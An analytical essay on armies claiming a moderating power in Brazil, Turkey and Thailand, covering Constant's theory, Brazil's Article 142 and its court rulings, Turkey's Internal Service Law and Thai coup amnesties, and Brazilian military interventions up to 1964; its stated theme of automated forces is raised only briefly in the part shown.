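# Armies as self-appointed arbiters in Brazil, Turkey and Thailand, and what replaces them when forces are automated

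## What a moderating power is and how armies came to claim it

A moderating power is an authority above the ordinary branches of government that settles conflicts between them. European writers first designed it for kings, and armies took it up later. In Brazil, Turkey and Thailand, officers have at various times claimed the right to step in when the president, parliament and courts could not agree, or when the officers thought an elected government threatened the basic order of the state. When officers use troops to settle such a conflict, they also decide, in effect, whom the troops obey.

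Armies can play this part because they are made up of people, who can refuse orders. No state today has a fully automated force, meaning one whose units carry out orders without any human who could refuse. If such a force existed, the role that officers have claimed would presumably disappear or pass to someone else, and it is not obvious to whom.

### Constant's neutral power

Benjamin Constant (1767–1830), a Swiss liberal active in French politics, wanted a way to correct one branch of government without another revolution. In 1814, in a text that later opened his *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*, he likened the executive, the legislature and the courts to three springs that have to work together. When they collide and jam, some force must put them back in place. He argued that this force has to come from outside the three branches, because any branch that held it would use it to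 destroy the others.

Constant found this force in a constitutional king, provided that people stopped treating the king as the executive. In his scheme, ministers govern, sign every act and answer for it. The king dismisses ministers who act improperly, dissolves an assembly that has become dangerous, and pardons individuals when a general penalty is too harsh in their case. Constant called this royal power a sort of judiciary for the other powers. *A chave de toda a organização política* (Lynch, 2024) traces the idea back to French moderates of 1789. It also notes that Constant listed seven royal powers in 1814, including an absolute veto and the right to declare war, but only four a year later: appointing and dismissing ministers, dissolving the lower house, creating members of the upper house, and granting pardons.

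Bacha e Silva and Souza Cruz, in *Poder Moderador, Forças Armadas e a Constituição Federal*, reconstruct Constant's reasons for expecting a king to be neutral. Because he inherits the throne, he is removed from the passions of the moment, and because he has no executive work to defend, the main thing he has to lose is his family's dignity. But Constant conceded that people do not always follow their real interest, so the constitution must also stop the king from doing the other powers' work himself.

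Two of Constant's historical examples bear directly on armies. In Rome, by his account, patricians and plebeians each wanted protection from the other. The patricians controlled the dictatorship and the plebeians controlled the tribunes, and each side used its office against the other. In Florence, the citizens could set up an emergency council, the *balia*, with power to remove any official. It could remove a man only by condemning, imprisoning or dispossessing him, so it did those things, and it eventually became the chief instrument of the Medici family. Constant concluded that a neutral power should be able to dismiss officials but not punish them. A minister who would lose only his post has less reason to fight dismissal than one who would be executed.

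### The emperor's powers in Brazil

Pedro I, the first emperor of independent Brazil, dissolved the assembly that was drafting a constitution and in March 1824 issued one of his own. It added a fourth branch, the *Poder Moderador*, to the usual three. Article 98, which Lynch, in *Entre o judiciarismo e o autoritarismo*, quotes in full, delegated this power to the emperor alone, so that he would watch over the independence, balance and harmony of the others. Article 99 put his person beyond legal responsibility. Article 101 supplied the means. The emperor could

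- appoint and dismiss ministers freely;
- dissolve the Chamber of Deputies, and prorogue or adjourn the General Assembly (the parliament);
- call the Assembly into extraordinary session;
- give or withhold assent to bills;
- pick senators, who sat for life, from lists of the three candidates with the most votes;
- suspend judges;
- pardon offenders, reduce sentences and grant amnesties;
- approve the resolutions of provincial councils, or suspend them for the time being.

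Scholars disagree about how closely Brazil followed Constant. Continentino and Figueiredo's *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas* (2026) stresses that Constant thought the head of the executive must never hold the neutral power, whereas Brazil's emperor headed both. The Carmelite friar Frei Caneca attacked the new power in 1824 as the master key of the nation's oppression. Lynch, however, argues that European kings of the period had the same powers, only listed under the executive, and that the Brazilian text, as legal drafting, copied Constant rather faithfully.

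Lynch has the better case on the list of powers, but he grants a real difference in structure. Constant had called the *distinction* between royal and executive power the key to political organisation, whereas Article 98 gave that title to the moderating power itself. An emperor could therefore see himself as an umpire, or as both umpire and ruler, and liberals and conservatives argued for decades over which he was. The constitution made the quarrel worse by requiring ministers to countersign the emperor's executive acts but not his moderating ones. The Council of State advised him on his moderating acts, but he was free to ignore it, so nobody clearly answered for them.

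In practice Pedro II, who reigned in his own right from 1840 to 1889, was no autocrat. Lynch cites a count of 37 cabinet departures in those years, of which the Chamber caused 19, the Crown 10, and the two together 3. The other 5 resulted from prime ministers' own decisions or miscellaneous causes. The count probably understates the emperor's influence, since it covers only who brought each cabinet down, not who chose the next one. Sitting governments rigged elections so heavily that they could face almost no opposition in the Chamber, and an opposition party could then take office only by force or through the emperor. When he judged the moment right, he asked an opposition leader to form a cabinet and dissolved the Chamber, and the new cabinet then engineered its own majority. The Liberals had revolted in 1842 and lost, and when the Conservative cabinet refused to pardon them, he replaced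 it with one friendlier to them and granted an amnesty in 1844.

### A role without a holder

In November 1889 the army deposed Pedro II, and Brazil became a republic. In Furtado's (2024) reading of the constituent assembly debates of 1890–91, the moderating power only appeared to dissolve, and the new constitution's silence about it was a political use of forgetting. The expectation that someone at the top should keep the political balance outlasted the emperor's office, and Lynch describes two groups that tried to take over the role. Liberal jurists such as Rui Barbosa wanted the Supreme Court to be the republic's moderator. Army officers drew on the conservative reading of the emperor's powers and claimed for the armed forces a right to watch over politics and to intervene whenever they thought subversive forces had captured the system.

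Neither group won outright. In the constitutional debates of 1932–34, the government tried to bring back a fourth power as a separate body. According to Lynch, the plan failed because one camp preferred the Court and the other a National Security Council. A dictatorship followed in 1937. The military's claim to a moderating power survived the dictatorship, and people who defend that claim today cite Article 142 of the 1988 constitution. While that constitution was being drafted, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a member of the drafting assembly and later president, wanted any moderating function to go to an elected president instead of the armed forces, who, in the words that Continentino and Figueiredo quote, "always liked having it".

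An army fits Constant's description poorly. It belongs to the executive, which is one of the powers to be moderated. It can arrest and kill, which was his complaint about the Florentine council, and its officers have careers, budgets and political opinions at stake in the outcome. A king can decide by himself to dismiss a minister, but an army is many people who have to stay united as they decide, and if they split, the country may be close to civil war. Like the old monarch, an army has a permanent place in the state, but it can also enforce its decision alone, which he mostly could not.

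### Moderators, guardians and rulers

*Soldiers in Politics* (1977), by the American political scientist Eric Nordlinger, sorts armies into three types by how far they intervene in politics. Moderators leave civilians in office but veto decisions they dislike, and they may force out one civilian government so that another can replace it. Guardians take over the government themselves, usually intending to preserve the existing order and leave after a few years. Rulers take over with larger plans for politics and the economy and set no date for leaving. The moderator type owes much to Alfred Stepan's account of Brazil. Brazil's army fits that type before 1964 and looks like a ruler afterwards. Turkey's resembles a guardian that sometimes went no further than a veto. Thailand's has moved among all three types, alongside a king whose own authority the scheme does not cover.

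Nordlinger's guardians are armies that govern. In the wider sense, guardianship is an army's claim to protect a founding doctrine or order against elected governments, and an army can make that claim for years without governing.

The typology describes whole armies over long periods, so it is of limited use in understanding a crisis whose outcome may depend on how one commander responds to an order.

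### Whom a soldier obeys

In ordinary times, lawful orders reach the commander through the chain of command, the line of office-holders that runs from the head of government or state through a minister and the generals to his unit. He has little to decide because he only has to recognise his superior, not judge the policy behind an order.

Many legal systems add an exception for orders that are plainly criminal. Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* describes the American version, in which courts presume that an order is lawful and a subordinate disobeys at his own risk. A court-martial sentenced one soldier who refused an anthrax vaccine to thirty days' confinement, a demotion and a bad-conduct discharge. The duty to disobey applies only when an order is to commit a crime and is so far beyond the commander's authority "as to admit of no rational doubt" that it is unlawful. A soldier who carries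 out a criminal order can plead obedience in his defence, unless he knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

Ghiotto doubts that this rule works even in an extreme case where the order looks plainly criminal. He imagines a president who loses an election, insists that he is still president, invokes the Insurrection Act (a statute that allows a president to use troops inside the United States) and orders a special forces team to kill his rival. The president's lawyers can make the order look legal by citing his constitutional authority or powers that Congress has delegated. Officers without legal training, who face punishment if they guess wrong, have good reason to go along.

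Better training and braver lawyers might help with that problem, but they would help less when a soldier does not know which of two people is his president. The duty to refuse an order depends on whether the act it demands is criminal. An order must also come from someone entitled to give it, and a test for criminal acts does not help a soldier identify that person.

Suppose that President Adler loses an election, declares the result void and stays in the palace. The congress swears in her opponent, Brandt. Both order the colonel who commands the capital's only garrison to guard the palace, but Adler tells him to let nobody in and Brandt tells him to let her in. Guarding a palace is no crime, so neither order is manifestly unlawful. Each president has appointed a defence minister and an army chief, so the colonel is under two complete chains of command, and a presumption that orders are lawful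 supports both equally. Keeping his troops in barracks favours Adler, who is already inside. A court ruling on who won would give the colonel an answer to follow, but a president who has rejected the election may well reject the ruling too.

This is a case of disputed command, in which two claimants each say that they lawfully command the armed forces. If Adler orders the colonel to fire on a peaceful crowd outside the gates, the duty applies and he must refuse. He could do so and still recognize her as president the next morning.

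### Four things an army can do in such a crisis

Accounts of a crisis like this tend to say that the army decided it. The phrase can cover four different functions.

The colonel may choose between the claimants. If he takes Brandt's orders and the other units follow, Adler's presidency is over. The colonel is then an arbiter in the strict sense, because he has in effect decided which claimant the forces obey.

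The colonel may instead refuse to clear the square for Adler, without taking orders from Brandt. He can refuse openly, or stall for two days and blame a fuel shortage. Courts, politicians and voters still have to settle who is president, but Adler can no longer settle it by shooting. Refusing requires much less of the colonel than choosing between the two men, because he doesn't need a view about who won.

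The third function, deterrence, operates before anyone gives an order. Months earlier, Adler considers voiding the election, but she cannot tell what the garrison would do, so she lets the count stand. Deterrence is the hardest of the four functions to measure because no order is given or refused, and a historian would find little trace of it. It can also do harm, since a president with every right to pass a land reform or cut the defence budget may drop the plan because the army's loyalty is uncertain.

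Finally, the officers may remove both presidents and supervise or rule through a council, which may promise elections within a year or stay for twenty. If Adler is still the sitting executive when they illegally force her out, they have carried out a coup. Her own illegal attempt to stay in power was a self-coup, but officers who end it by taking power also breach the constitution.

An army can perform some of these functions without the others, and they need different justifications. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd needs no theory of a moderating power, because the ordinary duty to refuse is enough. That duty does not entitle officers to pick the president or govern in the president's place, so they need a separate claim of right. Brazilian officers have used Constant's vocabulary to make that claim, but without the king or the limits Constant placed on him.

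## Constitutional texts and court rulings on the army's role

Officers who intervene in politics usually cite a law. In Brazil, they and their civilian supporters have cited Article 142 of the constitution. Turkish generals cited Article 35 of the Internal Service Law, which regulates duties and discipline inside the forces. Thai generals have used a 1914 martial law statute and, once in power, have commissioned constitutions that declare their own acts lawful.

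Constitutional texts and court rulings are good evidence of what an army claimed and how much legislators and judges conceded to it, but poor evidence of whom the troops obeyed. A garrison commander may follow his general out of habit, fear or conviction, and learn only afterwards which article justified it. Legal wording can still matter before an intervention, because an officer can more easily persuade others to join him if he can tell them the law is on their side.

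### Brazil's guarantor clause before 1988

Brazil's republican constitutions gave the armed forces a domestic task from the start. *Forças Armadas e a Constituição de 1988* (Freitas and Meyer, 2024) compares the wordings, in which "powers" means the branches of government.

| Constitution | Whom the forces obey | What they guarantee or maintain at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1891 | Their superiors in rank, within the limits of the law | The laws and the constitutional institutions |
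| 1934 | Their superiors in rank, within the law | The constitutional powers, order and the law |
| 1946 | The president as supreme authority, within the limits of the law | The constitutional powers, the law and order |
| 1988 | The president as supreme authority | The constitutional powers and, on the initiative of any of these, law and order |

The constitution of Brazil's dictatorship in 1937 dropped the armed forces' role as guarantor and required only that they faithfully obey the president. The military regime's 1967 constitution closely followed the 1946 formula.

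The phrase "within the limits of the law" caused most of the trouble. Read narrowly, it meant that a soldier need not carry out a criminal order. The historian José Murilo de Carvalho, cited by Freitas and Meyer, argues that it also allowed officers to judge whether the government's acts were legal and to punish those that were not. An army that reads the phrase this way obeys only governments it considers lawful. Rui Barbosa wrote the phrase into the 1891 constitution and, according to Continentino and Figueiredo, later denounced how others used it.

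### The drafting of Article 142

The assembly that wrote Brazil's present constitution in 1987–88 met two years after military rule ended, and the army lobbied it effectively. Ricardo Fiuza, the deputy who was rapporteur on the armed forces, admitted that three army colonels had helped him with his report and that part of the text had reached him already written. Continentino and Figueiredo show that his definition of the forces repeated, word for word, one that the army's communications centre had proposed. José Sarney, then president, and his army minister later recalled a risk of a coup, because the military wanted a clause that secured its power to intervene inside the country.

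General Euler Bentes Monteiro disagreed with other officers, telling the subcommittee on defence in July 1987 that the constitution should dismantle the army's historical role as a moderating power. He warned that accepting military intervention in politics as a constitutional purpose would put the armed forces above the branches of government and the state.

The drafters removed the phrase "within the limits of the law". In an explanation recorded that August, they called the forces essentially obedient and "not deliberative", with no right to assess the merits of orders from the constitutional powers. The change removed the old basis on which officers had judged governments, along with the constitution's plainest support for refusing an unlawful order. That support now has to come from criminal and military law.

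The army kept its "law and order" mission, but could now carry it out only if one of the branches of government took the initiative. Fiuza told the assembly that some of his colleagues understood the expression as giving the army supremacy over the other powers. He thought it restricted the army, and said that if people were determined to twist words, he could twist any expression they put in its place.

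### The article phrase by phrase

Article 142 describes the navy, army and air force as "permanent and regular national institutions". Justice Luiz Fux, who later wrote the leading opinion on the article, reads this to mean that the forces belong to the state rather than the government of the day, and so take no side in party disputes. The article also organises them on the basis of hierarchy and discipline, so they do not choose their own missions.

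Brazil's constitution places the armed forces "under the supreme authority of the President of the Republic". Justice Fux adopts an opinion from the Chamber of Deputies that the president is supreme over all other military authorities but not over the constitutional order.

The article then gives the forces three missions. The first, "defence of the Fatherland", has caused little dispute. The second, the "guarantee of the constitutional powers", is more difficult because the article does not specify what threatens these powers or who decides that a threat exists. The third is to guarantee law and order "on the initiative of any of these", meaning any of the constitutional powers. In the Portuguese text, the phrase about initiative applies only to law and order, so the article leaves open how the forces come to defend the powers themselves.

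Complementary Law 97 of 1999 fills part of this gap. The president decides on any use of the armed forces, either on his own initiative or at the request of the head of the Supreme Court, the Senate or the Chamber of Deputies. The forces may carry out law-and-order operations only after the president or a state governor certifies that the ordinary police are unavailable, non-existent or insufficient.

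### Martins's reading

The lawyer Ives Gandra da Silva Martins has long argued that Article 142 lets a branch of government call on the armed forces when another branch invades its powers. Bachur (2022), in *Forças Armadas e crise da democracia no Brasil*, quotes the 2011 version of this argument at length and then attacks it.

Martins starts from the real problem that courts can overreach. He complained that the Supreme Court had recognised same-sex unions and decriminalised the abortion of anencephalic foetuses, matters he thought belonged to Congress, and that the electoral court had removed elected governors. Article 49 gives Congress the task of protecting its legislative competence against the other branches. Martins infers that Congress may annul the effect of a court decision that invades this competence. If the Supreme Court ignores the annulment, Congress can hardly sue, because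 the Court would be judging the limits of its own power. On his reading of Article 142, a branch that has lost its competence to another is a constitutional power in need of a guarantee, so it may ask the armed forces to restore the law, and they may compel the Court to comply.

The reading has some merits that its critics tend to overlook. It gives the words "any of these" a purpose, because the drafters had little reason to mention the other branches if only the president could order the forces to act. It also does not let the army act without a request, and it does not obviously permit a military government. Senado Federal (2023), a technical note by the Senate's legal staff, cites a May 2020 news report in which Martins said it would be a coup for soldiers to remove justices and legislators from office.

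### The replies

The simplest reply is that Article 142 contains no test of "invasion", and Article 49 does not mention the armed forces. Bachur calls the test free improvisation. No procedure lets soldiers make a court change its mind, so the proposal amounts to using armed force against the Court. Congress can also lawfully answer a judgment it dislikes by amending the constitution. If it objected to same-sex marriage, it could have tried to rewrite the article on the family.

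As Fux acknowledges, Congress cannot use an amendment to abolish certain entrenched principles. The Court's interpretation may therefore be final when it bases a decision on one of them. Martins's complaint still holds in that narrow area, but it is about how much power judges have, and it does not follow that generals should hold that power instead.

Fux's most damaging argument is that Martins needs an army neutral among the three branches, but the constitution puts the president in command of it. If the president keeps command during the dispute, the executive can enforce its own view against the other branches. If he loses command because he is a party to the dispute, the commanders have to decide whether a request is justified, and they then act outside the "supreme authority" that the same article gives him. I see no version of Martins's reading that avoids both outcomes.

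Martins's reading would also give the president the power to do what the constitution treats as an impeachable offence. In *Medida Cautelar na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 6.457 Distrito Federal*, the 2020 preliminary decision in the case described below, Justice Fux points out that a president commits such an offence if he attacks the free exercise of another branch's powers or obstructs court decisions.

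Fux also relies on the drafting history, where his case is weaker. He quotes two legal scholars who ridicule the idea that the drafters hid a Trojan horse in the article for someone to discover three decades later. The assembly never adopted a moderating power. But by Fiuza's own account, some of its members read "law and order" as superiority over the other branches, and the army had pressed hard for the words. The result was a compromise that each side could describe in its own way, so the arguments from text and structure are stronger evidence against Martins's reading than the 1987 debates.

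### The injunction of June 2020

In 2020 the dispute moved from law journals into politics. At a cabinet meeting on 22 April, President Jair Bolsonaro cited Article 142 as authority for the armed forces to intervene and "restore order in Brazil", according to OAB (2023), an opinion of the Brazilian bar association. On 28 May he shared an interview with Martins under the title "Has the time come for 142?".

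Someone asked the Supreme Court to order that a law define how the forces should act when democracy is under threat. Justice Luís Roberto Barroso refused in June, on the ground that the article was already clear and fully in force. He added that democracies have no guardians. The Democratic Labour Party (PDT) brought the more important case, ADI 6457, a direct challenge to the parts of Complementary Law 97 that repeat and apply Article 142. It made three requests:

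- that the president's "supreme authority" cover only specific powers listed in Article 84 of the constitution;
- that the forces carry out their three missions only under a federal intervention in a state, a state of defence or a state of siege, all of which have their own procedures and controls;
- that the Court strike down the rule by which the president decides on requests from the other branches, and leave the initiative to the heads of the executive, the Senate, the Chamber and the Supreme Court.

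Fux granted a partial injunction the same month. He accepted the substance of the first request and rejected the moderating power, but he described his order as explanatory, saying that it neither reduced nor enlarged the president's constitutional powers.

### The ruling of April 2024

The full Court took almost four years to decide the case. In an online vote that closed on 8 April 2024, all eleven justices rejected the claim that the armed forces hold a moderating power, Agência Brasil reported in *Supreme Court asserts Armed Forces do not serve as "moderating power"*. They followed the opinion of Fux (2024), which granted the challenge in part.

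The Court held that the president may command the forces only for the tasks that the constitution gives him, and may not use this power to interfere with the independent working of the other branches. The "guarantee of the constitutional powers" means protecting all three branches against threats from outside, such as a coup or an armed uprising, and never defending one branch against another.

The Court kept the rule that the PDT wanted to abolish, under which the heads of Congress and the Supreme Court may ask for troops but the president decides. Nobody may turn the forces against a branch of government. Fux reasoned that the PDT's alternative would in practice place every head of a branch above the forces. If command were disputed, four officials with an equal right to start an operation could give a garrison four different orders. The drawback of the Court's rule is that Congress depends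 on the president for protection even when he is the one threatening it.

The Court also declined to confine the forces to the three emergency regimes. Fux listed presidential decrees from 2016 to 2020 that had sent soldiers to guard the Olympics, elections, prisons and the Amazon, and he would not invalidate them all. He limited law-and-order operations to exceptional, grave and concrete breaches of public security, after ordinary policing has failed. His list, which includes a decree covering the Paralympic torch relay, fits this test badly.

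Justice Flávio Dino proposed sending the judgment to the defence minister for circulation to every military unit and school, to clear up misinformation that had reached some members of the forces (Dino, 2024). According to the tally in Justice Toffoli's opinion, five members of the Court, including Toffoli, supported this addition, and the other six voted for Fux's text without it (Toffoli, 2024).

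Toffoli also conceded that the army had played a moderating role between 1889 and 1988, although no republican constitution gave it that power. In his account, it did so irregularly, by usurping the powers of others or because the officials responsible for settling crises had failed to act. The constitutions of that period therefore do not reliably show who settled Brazil's crises.

### What the ruling left open

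The judgment settles whether a president may send troops against Congress or the Court, but it is less helpful to an officer who receives such an order. The four-point holding limits the president's authority but contains no procedure for refusal, so a colonel still has to decide for himself whether a particular operation protects a branch or attacks it. A president ordering an attack would call it the protection of an election or of public order.

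The justices also did not address what happens if a president ignores a proper request from Congress. If the Supreme Court requisitions a federal intervention and the president refuses, that is an impeachable offence, but impeachment takes months and a building can be seized in an afternoon. The ruling also does not help resolve a dispute over who holds command, because both claimants can accept it in full.

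The threshold for law-and-order operations also remains loose. A 2001 decree allows them when the authorities merely presume that a disturbance is possible, and it lists elections among its examples. Freitas and Meyer question whether the decree exceeds the 1999 statute, and the 2024 holding does not mention the decree.

The injunction did not end the argument over Article 142. In 2021 the lawyer Amauri Feres Saad argued in a book that the armed forces could act to guarantee the constitutional powers even without a moderating power in the constitution. Continentino and Figueiredo name him as a principal author of the 2022 draft decree that would have put the electoral court under emergency control. They conclude that the correct interpretation of the article, however clear, has not been enough to stop attempts to break the constitutional order.

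Bachur therefore wants to amend the article, which would require a three-fifths vote in each house of Congress, in two rounds. In 2023 Carlos Zarattini and Alencar Santana, deputies from the governing Workers' Party, sought signatures for an amendment that would have removed the law-and-order mission. The 1988 wording was still in force when Continentino and Figueiredo published their call for revision in early 2026.

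### Turkey's Article 35

According to the Chamber of Deputies opinion that Dino quotes, no democratic country has given its armed forces the job of mediating between the branches. Turkey came fairly close until 2013. Article 35 of its Internal Service Law gave the armed forces the duty to "protect and safeguard" the Turkish homeland and the Republic as defined by the constitution. The officers who had seized power in 1960 passed this law in January 1961, but they took the wording from a 1935 army law that predated all of the republic's coups.

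Article 35 goes further than anything in the Brazilian texts because it makes protecting the republic a duty of the forces themselves and requires no request from a civilian body. It does not specify who decides that the republic is in danger, and generals concluded that they did. The officers of 1960 invoked the 1935 version. In the memorandum of March 1971 that brought down the government, the commanders threatened to take over the administration to fulfil their legal duty to protect the republic. When General Kenan Evren announced the coup of September 1980, he cited the Internal Service Law and declared that the forces were acting within the chain of command and on orders. The coup had removed the elected government above him, so he was at the top of that chain.

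The generals' reading of Article 35 of the service law has serious legal defects. The article protected the republic as defined by the constitution, and that definition includes an elected parliament. Officers who dissolve parliament therefore destroy part of what they have a duty to protect. An ordinary statute also cannot override the constitution, which places supreme command in parliament and has the president represent that command. No Turkish court could rule against the officers' reading while they held power. In June 2014 an Ankara court sentenced Evren and the other surviving leader of the 1980 coup to life imprisonment, but both died before their appeals ended.

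Parliament rewrote Article 35 in July 2013. It now requires the armed forces to defend the homeland against threats and dangers from abroad, maintain and strengthen military power as a deterrent, carry out missions abroad that parliament approves, and help maintain international peace. The change removed the domestic part of the old duty, including the phrase that coup leaders had quoted.

Three years later, in July 2016, a faction of the armed forces attempted a coup despite the repeal. The repeal may have made recruitment harder, since the plotters could no longer appeal to a statutory duty that every officer had learned, but the order of events does not show whether it did.

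### Thailand's martial law and the legality of success

Thailand's Martial Law Act dates from 1914, when the king was an absolute monarch. The king can proclaim martial law, but Section 4 also lets a local commander with at least one battalion or a fort under his command declare it if war or insurrection breaks out in his area. He must report to the government as soon as possible but does not need its permission. Ending martial law requires a royal proclamation. Under martial law, civilian officials must comply with the military's requirements on operations and public order. Soldiers may search, requisition and seize property, ban meetings and detain people for up to seven days, and nobody can claim compensation for resulting losses.

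This is a broad power, which lets a battalion commander lawfully put himself above the civilian authorities in his district without waiting for an order. But it is local, depends on war or insurrection, and does not allow him to dismiss the government or repeal the constitution. General Prayuth Chan-ocha stretched it in May 2014, when he imposed martial law on the whole country two days before he seized power. He could use the Act to move troops and control the streets of Bangkok, but the coup itself needed a different legal basis.

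In 1953, Thailand's Supreme Court heard the case of people accused of rebelling against a government that originated in the 1947 coup (No. 45/2496). It reasoned that overthrowing a government by force may be unlawful at first, but that the new government becomes a government in fact once the people accept it. Anyone who then tries to overthrow it is guilty of rebellion. In 1962 (No. 1662/2505), the Court went further, holding that when a revolutionary council has successfully seized power, its leader's orders to the people are law, even if neither the king nor a legislature has enacted them.

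There is a reasonable argument for treating a new regime's routine laws as valid. Courts still have to decide ordinary cases about debts, marriages and thefts after a coup, and voiding every decree issued since then would cause chaos. But this does not require judges to excuse the seizure of power itself. The 1953 reasoning also depends on popular acceptance, which is hard to measure when the new rulers can ban protests, and by 1962 the test was more or less whether the coup had succeeded.

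In a 2009 minority opinion, Justice Kirati Kanchanarin argued that courts should not recognise power taken by a coup, because doing so rewards the people who broke the constitution and encourages others to copy them.

Section 113 of Thailand's Criminal Code punishes the overthrow of the constitution with death or life imprisonment, but amnesty clauses protect Thai coup leaders from prosecution. After the 2006 coup, the interim constitution absolved those who had carried it out, and Section 309 of the 2007 constitution declared everything the interim text had treated as lawful to be constitutional. After the 2014 coup, Section 48 of the interim constitution exempted the participants from all liability, and Section 279 of the 2017 constitution confirmed the legality of the junta's orders and acts. When an activist group called Resistant Citizen tried to prosecute Prayuth and his colleagues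 for insurrection, the courts relied on the amnesty, and the Supreme Court ended the case in 2018.

Because successful coup makers receive amnesty and courts recognize their governments, Thai law effectively punishes only coups that fail. A plotter weighing his legal risk therefore has to estimate whether enough other units will join him. The content of the constitution he is about to abolish has little effect on that risk.

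### What each law offers a commander

The colonel at the palace gates would be in a different position under each of the three legal orders. In Turkey before 2013, he had an express duty to protect the republic, but the law named no one to decide when it was in danger, so he could persuade himself that he was obeying the law by acting against both presidents. In Brazil before the 2020 injunction, he could find respectable lawyers on both sides of an ambiguous clause. In Brazil since 2024, he can know that no president may use him against Congress.

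A Thai colonel deciding which side to back in a coup has less use for legal advice than for knowing what the other colonels will do. If his side wins, a court will probably recognise its orders and a new constitution will probably give him amnesty. If it loses, he may go to prison as a rebel.

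## The historical record in Brazil from 1889 to 1985

Brazilian officers had been removing governments for almost a century before anyone drafted Article 142. The first removal, on 15 November 1889, created the republic. Marshal Deodoro da Fonseca led rebel units to the army headquarters in Rio de Janeiro, where the prime minister, the Viscount of Ouro Preto, had taken shelter with a sizeable garrison to protect him. By Ouro Preto's account, he told Floriano Peixoto, the general responsible for the defence, to attack, but Floriano refused to fire on fellow Brazilians. The cabinet fell without a battle, and the monarchy had ended by evening. Deodoro and Floriano became the republic's first two presidents.

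Floriano's refusal decided the outcome, but neither he nor Deodoro was settling a conflict between branches of government. Officers had quarrelled with civilian ministers for years over discipline and officers' right to speak in public, and Deodoro may at first have meant only to bring down the cabinet. The army later backed Getúlio Vargas when he took power in 1930 and when he made himself dictator in 1937, but deposed him in 1945.

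### Stepan's moderating pattern

The best-known explanation of the later interventions is that of the American political scientist Alfred Stepan, in *Os Militares na Política*, the Brazilian edition of his 1971 book *The Military in Politics*. He argued that from 1945 to 1964 the army behaved as a moderator. Civilian politicians who had fallen out with a president called on officers for help, the officers checked or removed him, and they then handed power to other civilians. Borges Filho, in *Militares*, sets out the six parts of this pattern:

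- All the main politicians try to win officers over, and nobody expects an apolitical army.
- Officers disagree about politics but try to keep the institution united.
- Politicians accept that the army may sometimes check or remove a president, especially when large groups previously shut out of politics are mobilising.
- Civilian approval helps plotters to build a winning coalition, and civilian disapproval prevents one.
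- Officers and civilian elites both regard a short intervention as legitimate and long military rule as illegitimate.
- Education has given officers and civilian elites similar values, so officers tend to accept civilian leadership.

Stepan compared the crises of 1945, 1954, 1955, 1961 and 1964 and called them all coups, although some of the attempts failed. In 1945 the generals forced Vargas out, and the head of the Supreme Court governed until an election. In 1954 they demanded that Vargas, by then an elected president, step down. He shot himself, and his vice-president took over.

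To test whether an intervention's success depended on civilian support, Stepan read the editorials of nine newspapers from the weeks before each crisis. Where the intervention succeeded, the papers had condemned the government almost unanimously. General Golbery do Couto e Silva, a leading army strategist, told Stepan in a 1967 interview quoted by Borges Filho that a movement to depose a president needs public opinion to help convince the soldiers. He said the movements of 1945, 1954 and 1964 had that support, but that in 1961 the military chiefs acted against public opinion and had to retreat.

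Golbery's explanation is plausible, because plotters have to recruit hesitant colleagues, which is easier when respectable people are asking for a coup. The editorials are weaker evidence. They reflect the views of publishers and their better-off readers, and are little guide to the views of workers who supported Vargas or his heirs. An editor who hears that the garrisons are turning against a president also has a reason to turn against him, so some of the support may have followed the army's decision.

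### Lott and the election of 1955

Juscelino Kubitschek won the presidential election of October 1955 with about 36 per cent of the vote. João Goulart, a protégé of Vargas, won the vice-presidency. The National Democratic Union (UDN), which had lost three presidential elections in a row, argued that a winner needed an absolute majority, although the constitution did not require one. Some officers wanted to keep both men out of office.

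The war minister, General Henrique Teixeira Lott, wanted to punish a colonel who had attacked the election result in a funeral speech. Carlos Luz, acting president while Café Filho was ill, refused permission on 10 November. Lott resigned and was due to hand over his office the next day. That night he and General Odílio Denys, who commanded the troops in Rio, decided to strike first, and army units occupied the capital before dawn. Luz fled on a cruiser, hoping to set up his government in São Paulo. Coastal forts fired at the ship and missed, and the São Paulo garrison sided with Lott.

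Congress then removed Luz and installed the vice-president of the Senate. When Café Filho tried to return to office later that month, troops surrounded his home and Congress barred him as well. Kubitschek took office in January 1956.

*The Military and Politics in Brazil* (Castro, 2000) lists the episode as a "coup in defense of legality", and the name is accurate. Lott used troops against a sitting acting president, and Congress voted only after those troops had taken the city, but he was protecting a lawful election and did not keep power for himself. The ministers of the navy and air force supported Luz, so this was also a fight between services. The army won because it had most of the soldiers on land and because Denys's units followed him.

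Stepan adds that the movement to block Kubitschek failed largely because it would have had to install a joint civilian and military government, and many officers doubted that such a government would be legitimate. General Humberto Castello Branco had expressed such doubts that September at the Escola Superior de Guerra, the armed forces' war college. He asked whether officers had the political ability to solve the nation's problems, and warned that a regime of this kind would come in by force, survive by force and leave by force. He became the first president of Brazil's military regime in 1964.

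### The veto of 1961

President Jânio Quadros resigned on 25 August 1961 while Goulart, again vice-president, was visiting China. The three military ministers declared that Goulart must not return to take office. Denys, now war minister, led the veto, although he had helped to secure Goulart's inauguration as vice-president six years earlier. He had Lott, by then retired, arrested for publishing a manifesto supporting Goulart.

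Leonel Brizola, Goulart's brother-in-law and the governor of Rio Grande do Sul, barricaded himself in his palace in Porto Alegre and broadcast appeals to defend the constitution. The ministry in Rio ordered General José Machado Lopes, who commanded the Third Army, the strongest force in the region, to silence Brizola. On 28 August Machado Lopes went to the palace and told Brizola that he would support Goulart's right to the presidency.

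Machado Lopes disobeyed his lawful superior to uphold the lawful succession. His subordinates influenced his decision, because some of his divisional commanders already favoured Goulart and an attack on the palace might have split his army. Once he changed sides, the ministers could enforce their veto only by starting a civil war.

Later accounts say that the military leadership in Rio also ordered an air attack on the palace, and that sergeants at the Canoas air base, outside the city, stopped it by disarming the jets and deflating their tyres. The story relies heavily on participants' later recollections, so its details are less certain than the fact that no attack took place. If the story is accurate, junior airmen blocked an order without commanding anyone or choosing a president.

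As a compromise, Congress amended the constitution on 2 September to transfer most of the president's powers to a prime minister, and the crisis ended when Goulart took office five days later. The ministers had failed to keep him out of office but had weakened him. Voters restored his full powers in a referendum in January 1963.

### The garrisons in 1964

By early 1964 the economy was stagnating and inflation was rising. In March sailors mutinied in Rio and the government pardoned them, which alarmed even officers who did not object to Goulart's policies. Stepan argues that fear of mutiny temporarily united officers who remained deeply divided on other subjects.

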